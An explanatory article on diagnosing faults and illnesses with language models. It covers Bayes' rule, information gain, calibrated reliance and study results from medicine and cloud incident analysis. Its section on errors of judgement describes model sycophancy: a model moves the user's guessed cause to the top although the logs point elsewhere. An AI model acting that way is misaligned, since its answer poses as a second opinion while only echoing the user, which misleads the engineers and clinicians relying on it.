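# Human-AI collaboration in diagnosis and the calibration of reliance

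## What diagnosing with a language model involves

Diagnosis means inferring a cause from its symptoms. A doctor infers an illness from a patient's complaints, an examination and test results. An engineer infers the fault behind an outage from error messages, measurements and the system's recent history, which engineers call root cause analysis. People in both fields now put such cases to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request. The practice is new in software. In *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) reviewed research on using these models to analyse logs, the records of events that software writes as it runs. They found 145 papers published between 2020 and 2025, very few of them from before 2023.

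The person usually stays in charge of the case and has to work out both the cause and how far to follow the model next time. They can identify the cause correctly without learning anything about how far to follow the model.

### The diagnostic loop

Medicine and engineering describe diagnosis in similar ways. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, describes how clinicians gather information, interpret it, and form a working diagnosis, repeating these steps until they judge the explanation good enough. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from Google's book on keeping large computer systems running, describes how engineers propose causes that would explain what they see, test them, and repeat. Both accounts fit a loop of six steps: observe the symptoms, list the candidate causes (the hypotheses),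 choose a test, update, act, and learn the outcome.

Take an imaginary online shop. After a software release, its checkout starts to fail for some customers some of the time. The engineer on duty and a language model draw up a list, with a probability for each entry:

- **A (50%)**: the release exhausts the database connections, the limited number of links through which the shop's programs reach the database.
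- **B (25%)**: a database query has become slow.
- **C (15%)**: the outside payment provider is at fault.
- **D (10%)**: the cause is something not on the list.

Diagnosis starts with observation, before anyone lists possible causes, and the model's advantage at this stage is that it can read more than a person can. Logs mix ordinary language with identifiers and code, most lines are irrelevant, and the useful ones are often rare. Ma and colleagues describe models that read logs together with performance measurements, past incident tickets and source code. A person can see things that nobody logged. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, studied software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks, where experienced operators sometimes notice problems that the logs do not make obvious. They also sometimes guess wrong, and the time they write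 on a ticket can be several minutes after the fault began.

A model can list a dozen plausible causes in seconds, but it has more trouble getting local knowledge. *TSGuard* (2025), a paper on faults in cloud systems that run AI workloads, describes a warning that a network device would not open. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly ranked hardware failure as the most likely cause, which the paper explains by noting that models often lack knowledge of private, fast-changing infrastructure. An engineer who knows the system can also ask what touched it last, as Google's chapter recommends. In the shop, that question is a good part of why A starts at 50%.

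To help choose a test, a model can work out what each hypothesis predicts. A test's value can be measured by its expected information gain, the average amount by which it will reduce uncertainty about the cause. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* applies this approach to medical questions. The person is usually better placed to know a test's drawbacks. Turning on detailed logging, for instance, can make a slow system even slower and the result harder to interpret.

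Updating means changing the probabilities when the result comes in. Clinicians mostly do this by rule of thumb, according to *Transforming clinical reasoning*, even though one can describe it in terms of probability. Models also have trouble updating. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six openly available models through 48,000 simulated cloud failures. As Seegers and colleagues summarise the result, the models rarely revised an early theory, even when later evidence contradicted it.

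People often have to act before they are certain of the cause. Google tells its engineers to resist the instinct to look for the root cause during a major outage and to get the service working first. The shop's engineer might reverse the release while A is only the leading explanation. The model can draft the steps, but the decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the shop. The National Academies likewise accept that doctors may treat a patient under an uncertain diagnosis and learn from the response, but warn that improvement does not prove the diagnosis. If checkout recovers after the reversal, that supports A, but it also supports B if the slow query arrived in the same release. The payment provider may also have happened to recover in the same ten minutes.

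The last step, checking the diagnosis against the outcome, is the easiest to skip. Clinicians learn their own limits by comparing their diagnoses with what patients turned out to have, and the National Academies point out that a clinician who never hears the outcome will assume it was favourable. Likewise, an engineer who closes the ticket once the errors stop can assume the model's diagnosis was right without confirming the cause. The remedy is an outcome log, which records each diagnosis before the cause is known and then the cause once it is established.

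### Why the list needs D

D matters when the engineer rules out A and B. Without D, all the probability would then fall on C, and the payment provider would seem to be the proven cause even though no one had examined it. With D on the list, C and D stand at 15 to 10, so C rises only to 60%, and the remaining 40% is a reason to keep looking. Leaving D out gives every unlisted cause a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

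Google's chapter contains a case of this kind. An application on App Engine, the company's service for hosting other people's programs, became nearly ten times slower, and its use of processor time almost quadrupled. The engineers ruled out the usual causes, a surge in traffic and a change of configuration. A developer then noticed that the slowdown coincided with a kind of database request that often indicates a missing index. The engineers dropped that theory when they saw that images, which didn't come from the database, were also loading slowly. The true cause, which nobody had suspected early on, was an old bug in the application's access control. An automated security scan had triggered the bug and created thousands of stray access records within half an hour, and the application then checked all of them on every request.

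A language model's top hypotheses can also miss the right diagnosis. Seegers and colleagues had a group of Claude Sonnet 5 agents (model sessions that can call tools) generate and rank hypotheses for twelve past truck incidents. Two engineers compared the top three hypotheses for each incident with the known repair. For three incidents, neither engineer accepted any of them.

### Updating the case with Bayes' rule

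Bayes' rule gives the exact size of an update. In its odds form it compares two hypotheses at a time. For an observation E and the causes A and C:

P(A given E) / P(C given E) = (P(A) / P(C)) × (P(E given A) / P(E given C))

The left side is the odds after the observation. On the right, the first factor is the odds before the observation, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if A is the cause divided by its probability if C is the cause. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

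Suppose the engineer finds that the order-history page, which uses the database but never contacts the payment provider, also fails sometimes. She puts the chance of such failures at 60% if the cause is either A or B. If the cause is the payment provider, she puts it at 10%, since something else would have to be wrong with that page. For D she guesses 30%, because she can't make a definite prediction from an unnamed cause.

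The odds of A against C start at 50:15, or about 3.3:1. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, gives new odds of 20:1. The odds of A against D rise from 5:1 to 10:1, and the odds of A against B stay at 2:1. A, B, C and D are now in the proportion 20:10:1:2, and dividing each number by their sum, 33, gives their probabilities.

| Cause | Before | Chance of the observation | After |
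|---|---|---|---|
| A: connections exhausted | 50% | 0.6 | 61% |
| B: slow query | 25% | 0.6 | 30% |
| C: payment provider | 15% | 0.1 | 3% |
| D: not on the list | 10% | 0.3 | 6% |

The payment provider (C) is now nearly ruled out. The connection theory (A) rose from 50% to 61% only because the observation counted against C. The observation did not help distinguish A from B, its nearest rival, so an engineer who misread the rise and started enlarging the connection pool now would be acting on evidence that fits a slow query equally well.

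### Four ways the judgement goes wrong

The arithmetic assumes that both parties weigh the evidence fairly. Four errors matter most here, and they differ in who commits them.

**Anchoring** is giving too much weight to the first explanation one sees when making later judgements. For example, the engineer reads A at the top of the model's list and still believes it after the monitoring screen shows plenty of free connections. A model can also anchor, as happened in the simulated cloud failures.

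**Confirmation bias** is seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that supports the explanation one already favours. An engineer who suspects the payment provider might search only the payment logs, find a few timeouts, and never open the order-history page. A model with access to the logs can run an equally one-sided search.

**Automation bias** is a purely human error in which a person accepts an automated suggestion without the scrutiny it needs. For example, the model names A, and the engineer raises the connection limit without checking the connection count, which was one click away.

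**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The engineer types that the payment provider is surely at fault again, and the model moves C to the top although the logs it was given point to the database. This time the model errs, and its answer looks like a second opinion but only repeats the engineer's guess.

Sycophancy and anchoring can be hard to distinguish in a model's output. In one of the truck incidents, the person who filed the ticket blamed the speed control. A single agent working from that ticket built all three of its hypotheses around braking and speed, and missed the defect. It may have deferred to the reporter or just started from the first theory in its input, but the harm to the engineer reading the output is the same either way.

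### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trusting a model is different from relying on it. The usual distinction comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which in diagnosis means how far the person's final answer follows the model's. Trust affects reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on people who ask language models about their health, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed users' reliance but not their trust. A questionnaire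 about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing how people use a model.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and keeping one's own view when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Lee and See give older examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Suppose a model names the right cause in 80 of 100 incidents. An engineer who always follows it will be right 80 times, perhaps more often than she would have been alone. But she will have over-relied on it in the other 20, because she never distinguished its good advice from its bad.

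Stated probabilities could help her do that if they are calibrated, meaning that claims made at 80% prove right 80% of the time. A single incident can't test this. If the shop's trouble turns out to be the slow query, that doesn't make the 50% on A a mistake. The engineer would need to collect many hypotheses marked 50% and count how many proved true. A model that is right half the time and attaches 50% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help her decide which answers to accept. The literature also uses "calibration" for a match between a person's trust and a system's abilities (Lee and See) and for a clinician's growing awareness of her own accuracy (the National Academies).

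### Why most trials come from medicine

Most controlled trials of people diagnosing with language models come from medicine. This concentration is specific to diagnosis. Among the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, education, business and leisure were the common settings, and 20 used novices. Medicine probably dominates diagnosis trials because it has many written cases with agreed answers, many trained people who can all attempt the same case, and a long habit of running trials. Software incidents are harder to turn into test questions. Seegers and colleagues had to work out the correct answer for each incident by hand from the eventual repair, which is partly why their set has only twelve. Even when they could see the repair, the two engineers disagreed about the hypotheses, with one accepting a top-three hypothesis in nine cases and the other in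 four.

Medical results do not carry over to software unchanged, because testing a possible cause is often faster and safer in software. Trying to connect to the shop's database takes seconds and harms nobody. By contrast, the National Academies describe a 90-year-old lawyer with a new growth in his lung. A biopsy was so dangerous, and cancer so likely, that his doctors were comfortable treating him for cancer without one. Engineers can also often reverse a release and restore it an hour later, which surgeons cannot do with an operation. Sometimes engineers can reproduce a fault at will on a spare copy of the system, which comes about as close to proving its cause as diagnosis can.

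These advantages have exceptions. According to Google's chapter, some faults depend on rare timing or on a state that nobody can safely recreate in a live system. The mining trucks differ even more from the web shop. Engineers can query a cloud service while it runs and draw on thousands of similar past outages, but a truck incident leaves only one recording of one physical run. Truck failures are also too varied and too rare for engineers to diagnose the next one from old tickets.

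## How a model produces ranked hypotheses, and how far the ranking can be trusted

The shop engineer's list gave four hypotheses, each with a probability. A language model can write such a list without doing anything like the Bayes' rule calculation. It produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece by how likely it is to follow the text so far. The same process produces the hypotheses, their order and their percentages, so the list depends heavily on what the engineer gives the model and how she asks.

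### From the case to a list

A model's input, or prompt, combines instructions with material about the case. Studies differ widely in how much material they supply. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from five cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub. They gave each model only an incident's title and a summary of its symptoms, after deleting any sentences that revealed the cause. Riddell and colleagues supplied far more for their simulated cloud failures: alerts from logs, performance measurements and traces (records of a request's path from one program to the next), and a map of how the system's parts depend on one another.

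Giving a model more material can make its list of hypotheses worse. Riddell and colleagues withheld one kind of alert at a time. Accuracy in locating the fault typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points without performance measurements, and the models misjudged the type of fault more often without logs. But removing the traces raised the share of fully correct hypotheses by up to 7 points. The traces were long and noisy, and the models tended to follow the calls between programs while overlooking other connections, such as which programs ran on the same machine. An engineer who pastes in every file she has may therefore make it harder for the model to find the useful lines.

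The instructions also affect how many hypotheses a model returns. Riddell and colleagues asked for exactly three and noticed that models often padded the list with weakly supported second and third entries. A third-ranked hypothesis may therefore be there only to reach the requested number.

The prompt usually asks for the most likely cause first, and the ranking is the order in which the model lists the causes. Researchers can also rank the causes after the model has written them. Tran and colleagues generated ten separate predictions for each incident and sorted them by the model's confidence scores. Researchers can also run the same prompt many times and count how often each cause appears. These methods can rank the same causes differently.

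Many systems let the model look things up before it answers. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes one for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, and reports one leading cause instead of a list. When an alert arrives, ARGUS gives the model a prompt containing up to three written troubleshooting procedures, up to three similar past incidents, and any background notes on the affected part of the system. The model then requests live data, reads the result and decides whether to request more. If it tries to finish without a minimum of evidence, ARGUS makes it continue investigating. For a program that keeps crashing, for example, the model must fetch both the program's state and its logs before it can finish.

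Live data can separate causes that look identical in the alert. Senja and colleagues triggered the same warning, that too few copies of a program were running, with three different faults: a version of the program that didn't exist, a health check that always failed, and a command with an invalid argument. ARGUS used live data to identify the right fault each time.

The tools in Riddell and colleagues' experiments helped much less. For the strongest models, answering in a single pass usually worked about as well as investigating step by step. Llama 3.2, a small Meta model from 2024, located the fault in one of its three hypotheses in 31% of cases in a single pass, but in 5% when it had to plan and carry out an investigation. A likely reason for the difference from ARGUS is that these tools only looked up alerts and parts of the system map that were already in the single-pass prompt, so using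 them added steps but no new evidence.

Showing a model past incidents can help or mislead it. Kubernetes alerts share so much vocabulary that unrelated incidents look alike, and ARGUS had only ten past incidents to draw on, so its designers made it ignore all but fairly close matches. Tran and colleagues tested the effect of past incidents more directly by adding the five most similar ones to the prompt of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The causes it proposed came slightly closer in meaning to the official ones. Its proposed fixes improved more, perhaps because many different faults have the same remedy, such as undoing a change.

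### Top-k accuracy and coverage

Researchers usually judge a ranked list by its top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the true cause is among the first k hypotheses:

top-k accuracy = (cases with the true cause in the first k places) / (all cases)

Coverage measures whether the true cause is anywhere on the list, regardless of its position. If a model produces five hypotheses for each of five incidents, and the engineers later establish every cause, coverage is the share of incidents whose list includes the true cause.

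| Incident | Position of the true cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1st |
| 2 | 3rd |
| 3 | 1st |
| 4 | 5th |
| 5 | not on the list |

Top-1 accuracy is 40% (2 out of 5), top-3 accuracy is 60%, and coverage is 80%. An engineer who acts on the first hypothesis would be wrong in three of the five incidents, although in two of those three the true cause is lower on the list.

A model can reason well and still rank the wrong hypothesis first. If the probabilities on the shop's original list were perfectly calibrated, the first hypothesis, at 50%, would be wrong in half of such incidents, while the first three would include the cause in 90%. The evidence at that stage doesn't distinguish the candidates any better, so narrowing them further requires another test.

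Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, found a large gap of this kind in medicine. Across 143 difficult cases, o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% but put it first in only 52%. When the correct diagnosis was on the list, the model ranked another one above it about a third of the time. The Solution Investigator Agent, an AI agent for troubleshooting, shows a similar gap between including the right answer and selecting it.

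A top-k figure also needs a comparison with chance. One of the two systems that Riddell and colleagues studied had five types of fault, so three different random guesses would include the right type 60% of the time. Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, an Alibaba model from 2025, scored 51% in a single pass. It could fall below chance because its three hypotheses could place the same type of fault in three different parts of the system.

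### Why two medical studies seem to disagree

The 143 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, a series of difficult hospital cases that researchers have used to test diagnostic programs since the 1950s. Two physicians scored each list from 0 to 5. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, defines a 5 as a list that includes the exact diagnosis and a 0 as a list with nothing close. Because the journal publishes these cases, some of them might have been in o1-preview's training data. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

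The emergency cases are better evidence because they came from private hospital records. They involved 76 patients at a Boston hospital. At three points in each patient's stay, o1 (the full version, from December 2024) and two experienced internal medicine doctors each listed up to five diagnoses based on the written record. Two other doctors scored the lists without being told who had written them, and could rarely guess. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

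| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over both doctors was smallest at admission, when the record contained the most information. With 76 patients, its lead at triage was nine patients over one doctor and thirteen over the other. The scoring was also rough, with the two raters giving the same list the same score only 54% of the time. The doctors could read about the patient but could not see or hear her, as they normally would. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, partly because emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and where to send a patient, which they can do without an exact diagnosis.

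In the same month, Rao, Esmail, Lee and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic, concluding in *JAMA Network Open* that off-the-shelf models were not ready for safe use in clinical reasoning. They collected 16,254 responses from 21 models on 29 cases. The models failed on more than 80% of early differential diagnoses and on under 40% of final diagnoses.

The choice of models explains little of the disagreement. According to the science news site Technology Networks, the 21 models ranged from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, to xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which were released in 2025 and are newer than o1. The clinical reference service Epocrates reports that models built for step-by-step reasoning did better but had the same basic weaknesses.

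Brodeur and colleagues report that o1 outperformed doctors, while Rao and colleagues report how often models failed. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can fail often and still outperform doctors. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in a third of patients, while the doctors missed it in almost half.

How the lists are scored probably matters more. On the 143 journal cases, o1-preview's failure rate was 48% if the first diagnosis had to be exactly right, 22% if the exact diagnosis could appear anywhere on the list, and 2% if a helpful suggestion was enough.

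There is a hint in Rao and colleagues' own results that they used a strict definition. Their main score, as HealthDay (2026) describes it, combines accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning, one of them differential diagnosis. It plots the five accuracies on the axes of a chart and takes the area of the polygon they form. If the axes are evenly spaced and the score is a share of the largest possible area, then:

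score = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

where each r is the accuracy in one area, from 0 to 1. A model with 20% accuracy in differential diagnosis and perfect accuracy in the other four could score at most (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 5, or 68%. Technology Networks gives the score of GPT-5 and Grok 4 as 78%. Either those two models failed far less often than the rest, or a list could count as a failure and still earn a good deal of partial credit. The second seems likelier, since a list can name several sensible diagnoses and still omit one that the answer key requires.

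Differences between the tasks would lead to such omissions. Brodeur and colleagues checked whether a list contained the one diagnosis that doctors eventually established. Early in a teaching case, a good answer may need to include every illness the doctor should consider. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the cases in the *JAMA Network Open* study came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Their final diagnoses may be fairly easy to recognise once all the findings are available.

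One of Brodeur and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests the same thing. Using 18 teaching cases, they measured what proportion of the illnesses too dangerous to overlook appeared on the first list. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly better than for doctors or GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a real advantage. Still, a model's lead in finding the eventual diagnosis is weak evidence that its first list is complete, as a doctor needs it to be when using it to decide what to rule out.

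### Results from software incidents

Results for software vary even more between studies, but the reason is easier to find. Riddell and colleagues report the lowest accuracy. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 and counted a hypothesis as correct only if it named both the faulty part and the type of fault. On the smaller of the two systems, the best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, gave a correct first hypothesis in 31% of cases and a correct one among its three in 36%. On the larger system, the best results were 3.5% and 8.8%.

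In the medical results, counting diagnoses beyond the first added 26 points to o1-preview's accuracy, but here, counting all three hypotheses added only about 5 points to Qwen's. Reordering Qwen's list would have helped very little, because the true cause was usually missing from it. Riddell and colleagues chose models that a company could run on its own machines to protect its data. These models were fairly weak even at the time of testing, so the results may not hold for larger commercial models.

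To find out why the hypotheses were wrong, the researchers read samples of the models' written reasoning and sorted the errors into 16 kinds. They had GPT-5 look for those errors in 3,073 records, and two of the researchers checked 30 of its verdicts and largely agreed. The errors included citing an alert that didn't exist, naming a cause that came after its effect, and blaming the component that reported a problem instead of the one that had it.

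The four errors most strongly linked to wrong answers were anchoring, repeating steps without making progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and failing to revise a belief that later evidence contradicted. When any of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. The errors may not have caused the wrong answers, since a hard case could produce both. But an engineer can see most of them by reading the model's reasoning, so they are useful warning signs.

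Tran and colleagues included commercial models and still found low accuracy. They checked 375 predictions by hand from GPT-4.1, Qwen 3 and a smaller model derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They did not manually check predictions from GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study. Only 99 of the 375 predictions (26.4%) matched the official cause, and just 7 of those matched it precisely. Most of the other 92 matches were right in substance but lacked detail.

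A wrong answer can score well on automatic measures that compare its wording and meaning with the official explanation. In one incident, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests. The official cause was a change to the configuration of a load balancer, which distributes traffic between machines. The model's answer was a failure of the file upload function, probably in "the backend service, API, or database", which mostly restates the symptom. It scored well because the answer and the official explanation both mention users and file uploads.

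The manual check is much stronger evidence than the automatic measures, which have another problem. On one of them, the paper reports a lower score for many models' best prediction out of their top five than for their first prediction alone, which is impossible if the first is among the five.

ARGUS did far better than any of these models, naming the true cause in all ten of its test incidents, although raters judged two of the ten explanations only partly correct. Its model was newer, but the evidence available to it probably mattered more. ARGUS could inspect the system while the fault was present, whereas nothing in the summary of the file upload incident pointed to a load balancer, so even an expert engineer could only have guessed. However, the ARGUS test was small and fairly easy. The researchers introduced the faults themselves, most were configuration mistakes, and ARGUS attempted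 each one only once. Its perfect score supports giving a model access to live evidence, but is weak evidence of how often ARGUS would be right in ordinary use.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A ranking doesn't show how far ahead the first hypothesis is, so the engineer also needs a measure of confidence. She can ask the model for a confidence score, run the model repeatedly and count how often it gives the same answer, or use a rule that scores the evidence behind the answer.

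The easiest way to get a model's confidence in a diagnosis is to ask for a number, but that number may not match how often the model is right. If o1-preview had attached 90% to each of its first diagnoses in the 143 journal cases, it would have been overconfident by 38 percentage points. Senja and colleagues included such a score in a prototype of ARGUS but dropped it after finding that it was uncalibrated and changed when they reran the same scenario. They don't report the size of either problem. The two 2025 papers they cite on poor calibration concern writing and summarising computer code, and the findings may not apply to diagnosis.

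Tran and colleagues' manual check gives a rough measure of the models' overconfidence. The three models could decline to answer when the evidence was too thin, but of the 276 cases they didn't get right, they declined in only 16 and named a wrong cause in the other 260. An engineer who trusted the models whenever they named a cause would have been right only 28% of the time.

Models do better when the question is about a known probability. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five primary care cases and asked how likely a disease was before and after a test result. They compared its answers with reference values that an expert panel drew from the medical literature, and with 553 clinicians' answers. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than the model's. After a test for poor blood supply to the heart, o1-preview came substantially closer to the reference value than either the clinicians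 or GPT-4. This is useful for updating a probability after a test, but it doesn't test calibration in the usual sense, because a model can estimate how common a disease is among patients with a positive test and still misjudge how often its own diagnoses are right.

A user can estimate confidence in a hypothesis by running the same case several times and counting how often that hypothesis comes first, which avoids asking the model to judge itself. Suppose the shop's engineer submits the same case ten times. The connection theory comes first in seven answers, the slow query in two and the payment provider in one, so she gives the connection theory 70% confidence. She has to group the answers by meaning, since "connection pool exhausted" and "too many open database connections" are the same hypothesis. If the answers vary widely, the model's first choice is close to arbitrary.

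She learns less if the runs agree, because all ten share the same model and prompt, and therefore the same gaps. If nobody told the model about yesterday's change to the load balancer, it may wrongly name the database as the cause in all ten runs. Riddell and colleagues suggest checks of this kind as a remedy for the reasoning errors they found, but they did not test whether agreement predicted a correct answer. The 70% measures how stable the answer is, and the engineer can learn how accurate it is as a probability only by comparing such figures with outcomes.

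ARGUS replaced the model's own score with a fixed rule. The rule counts how many of the model's requests for live data succeeded and how many of three kinds of background material (procedures, past incidents and notes) contributed to the prompt.

| Successful data requests | No background material | Some background material |
|---|---|---|
| None | Very Low | Low |
| Under 60% | Low | Medium |
| 60% to 99% | Medium | High |
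| All | High | High with one kind, Very High with two or three |

Anyone can check such a label, and the same evidence trail always produces the same label. But Senja and colleagues did not test whether diagnoses with higher labels were more often correct. Their ten incidents could hardly have shown this, since ARGUS never named a wrong cause. Readers can still apply the rule to the published counts and compare the labels with the raters' verdicts.

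| Test incidents | Label under the rule | Raters' verdict on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Surge of errors, crashing program | Very High | Partly correct |
| Five other incidents with no failed requests | Very High | Fully correct |
| Lost machine, full disk, faulty data copy | High | Fully correct |

The rule would give the highest label to both of the weaker diagnoses and a lower label to the three incidents with failed requests, all of which had fully correct diagnoses. These ten incidents show that collecting all the requested evidence is different from interpreting it correctly, but they are far too few to show that the rule is misleading.

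The rule also can't count evidence that the model had no way to request. One of the six engineers the researchers interviewed described a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that Kubernetes could not download a program. The underlying cause was a clean-up policy in Amazon's cloud that had deleted the program's files. ARGUS had no access to that service, so it made no request there that could have failed and lowered the label.

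Two of the engineers found the label useful, while three ignored it under pressure or thought it harmful, mainly because they wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right and the label only described the evidence. Several engineers suggested that missing evidence should lower the label but that nothing should raise it beyond what the evidence supports. Senja and colleagues plan to add this rule in a later version and to have ARGUS report which parts of the system it could not observe.

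## Choosing tests that separate the candidate causes

When the evidence fits several causes equally well, the engineer needs another test to tell them apart. A model will readily suggest a dozen checks, most of them reasonable. The useful ones are discriminating tests, whose expected results differ between the candidate causes.

### Measuring what a test is worth

The model might suggest two tests for the shop's original list of causes, as it stood before the engineer looked at the order-history page. One is to search the logs for connection timeouts. The other is to put the previous release back on a single server and see whether that server's errors fall. The engineer and the model estimate how likely each test is to be positive under each cause.

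| Cause | Probability | Log search finds timeouts | Errors fall after the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: connections exhausted | 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B: slow query | 25% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C: payment provider | 15% | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| D: not on the list | 10% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Timeouts are likely under every cause because almost anything that slows the shop also ties up connections. The rollback estimates assume that each server keeps its own pool of connections, so returning one server to the old release would relieve only that server. A slow query slows the database that all the servers share, so a server running the old release would still have to wait.

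Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a test that comes out positive with probability p, the entropy of the result is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when p is 90%, and zero when the result is certain. The expected information gain of a test is then:

gain = H(result) − average of H(result given the cause)

where the average weights each cause by its probability. H(result) measures how unsure the engineer is of the result now. The average measures how unsure she would still be if someone told her the cause. Only the difference between them can teach her anything about the cause.

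For the rollback, the average is 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.25 × 0.47 + 0.15 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 0.72, or 0.47 bits.

| | Log search | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of a positive result | 80.5% | 50.25% |
| Entropy of the result | 0.71 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Average entropy given the cause | 0.65 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.06 bits | 0.53 bits |

The shop's list starts with 1.74 bits of uncertainty, so on average the rollback will remove almost a third of it and the log search hardly any. By the same formula, checking the order-history page was expected to remove 0.11 bits.

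These figures depend on the estimates in the table. If the engineer were less sure that each server has its own pool, she might raise the chance of a positive rollback under B from 0.1 to 0.6. The gain from the rollback would then fall to 0.36 bits, still several times that of the log search.

A test can have an unpredictable result and still be useless. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game of 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden person or thing by asking yes-or-no questions. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is hard to predict, but knowing who the person is would barely help the player predict it. In this example, the player gains 0.01 bits of information from asking that question and 0.80 bits from asking whether the person is European.

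### How confirmation bias enters through the choice of test

If A is true, both tests have a 90% chance of a positive result. They differ in what happens if it is false.

| Cause | Before | Timeouts found | No timeouts | Errors fall | Errors do not fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 56% | 26% | 90% | 10% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 26% | 5% | 45% |
| C | 15% | 13% | 23% | 1% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 6% | 26% | 4% | 16% |

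If the connection theory is wrong, the log search will still find timeouts 71% of the time, but the rollback will come out positive only about 11% of the time. A failed rollback lowers the probability of A to 10% and makes the slow query the most likely cause. The log search cannot make any other cause more likely than A, because even if it finds no timeouts, A only falls level with B and D.

An engineer can therefore favour her own theory even if she reads every result correctly. She believes the connections are exhausted, thinks of something she would see if they were, looks for it and finds it. Her mistake was choosing a test that would probably have given the same result if she were wrong. Three independent positive results as weak as the log search would raise the probability of A to only 66%, but they could easily feel like proof. Three searches of the same logs would not even be independent.

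The wording of a request to a model can have the same effect. If she asks how to check whether the connections are exhausted, the model is given only one cause and may well suggest the log search. She would do better to give it the whole list of causes and ask which test result would differ most between A and B. She can also ask what she would expect to see if A were false.

### Cost, delay and risk

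Information gain doesn't account for how long a test takes. Suppose the log search takes one minute and the rollback ten. The log search then gains slightly more per minute, 0.06 bits against 0.05, but the engineer would learn nothing by repeating it. She would do best to start the rollback and search the logs while it runs.

The rollback also carries more risk, because the old release might be unable to read data that the new one has written and would then cause errors of its own. Trying it on one server limits the damage to a fraction of the customers and leaves the other servers for comparison. If the payment provider recovers during the test, errors will drop on every server, not just the one she changed.

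Sometimes separating two causes isn't worth the delay because both have the same remedy. If the slow query arrived in the same release, reversing the release on every server would fix either A or B. If errors had a 0.9 chance of falling under either cause, the full reversal would provide 0.41 bits of information, less than the single-server test. But the shop would be working again, and the engineer could separate the causes later on a spare copy of the system.

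Repairs and changes can therefore serve as tests. Breese and Heckerman (1996), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, distinguish three kinds of action: observing a device, repairing a part and watching what happens, and changing the device's configuration and watching what happens, as in the single-server rollback. A Microsoft report of the same title assigns separate costs to observing and repairing each part, and notes that some parts are very hard to observe. A technician can easily reinstall a driver, the file that lets a computer work with a device, but can hardly tell by inspection whether the old one is corrupt. In such cases the repair may be the cheapest test. *Decision theoretic troubleshooting* represents these choices as a tree and adds up the observation and repair costs along each path, so a cheap observation is worthwhile only if it saves enough on later repairs.

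### From circuits to language models

Programs chose tests this way long before language models. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes the General Diagnostic Engine, a program built for digital circuits that chose the measurement that would leave the least expected entropy among the possible faults.

In one example circuit, three multipliers feed two adders. Each multiplier should produce 6, so both adders should produce 12, but one produces 10. The multiplier that feeds both adders can't be the only faulty part, because the other adder's result would then be wrong too. The most likely explanations are a fault in the adder that produced 10 or in the multiplier that feeds only that adder. The best next step is to measure that multiplier's output. A reading of 6 would point to the adder and a reading of 4 to the multiplier.

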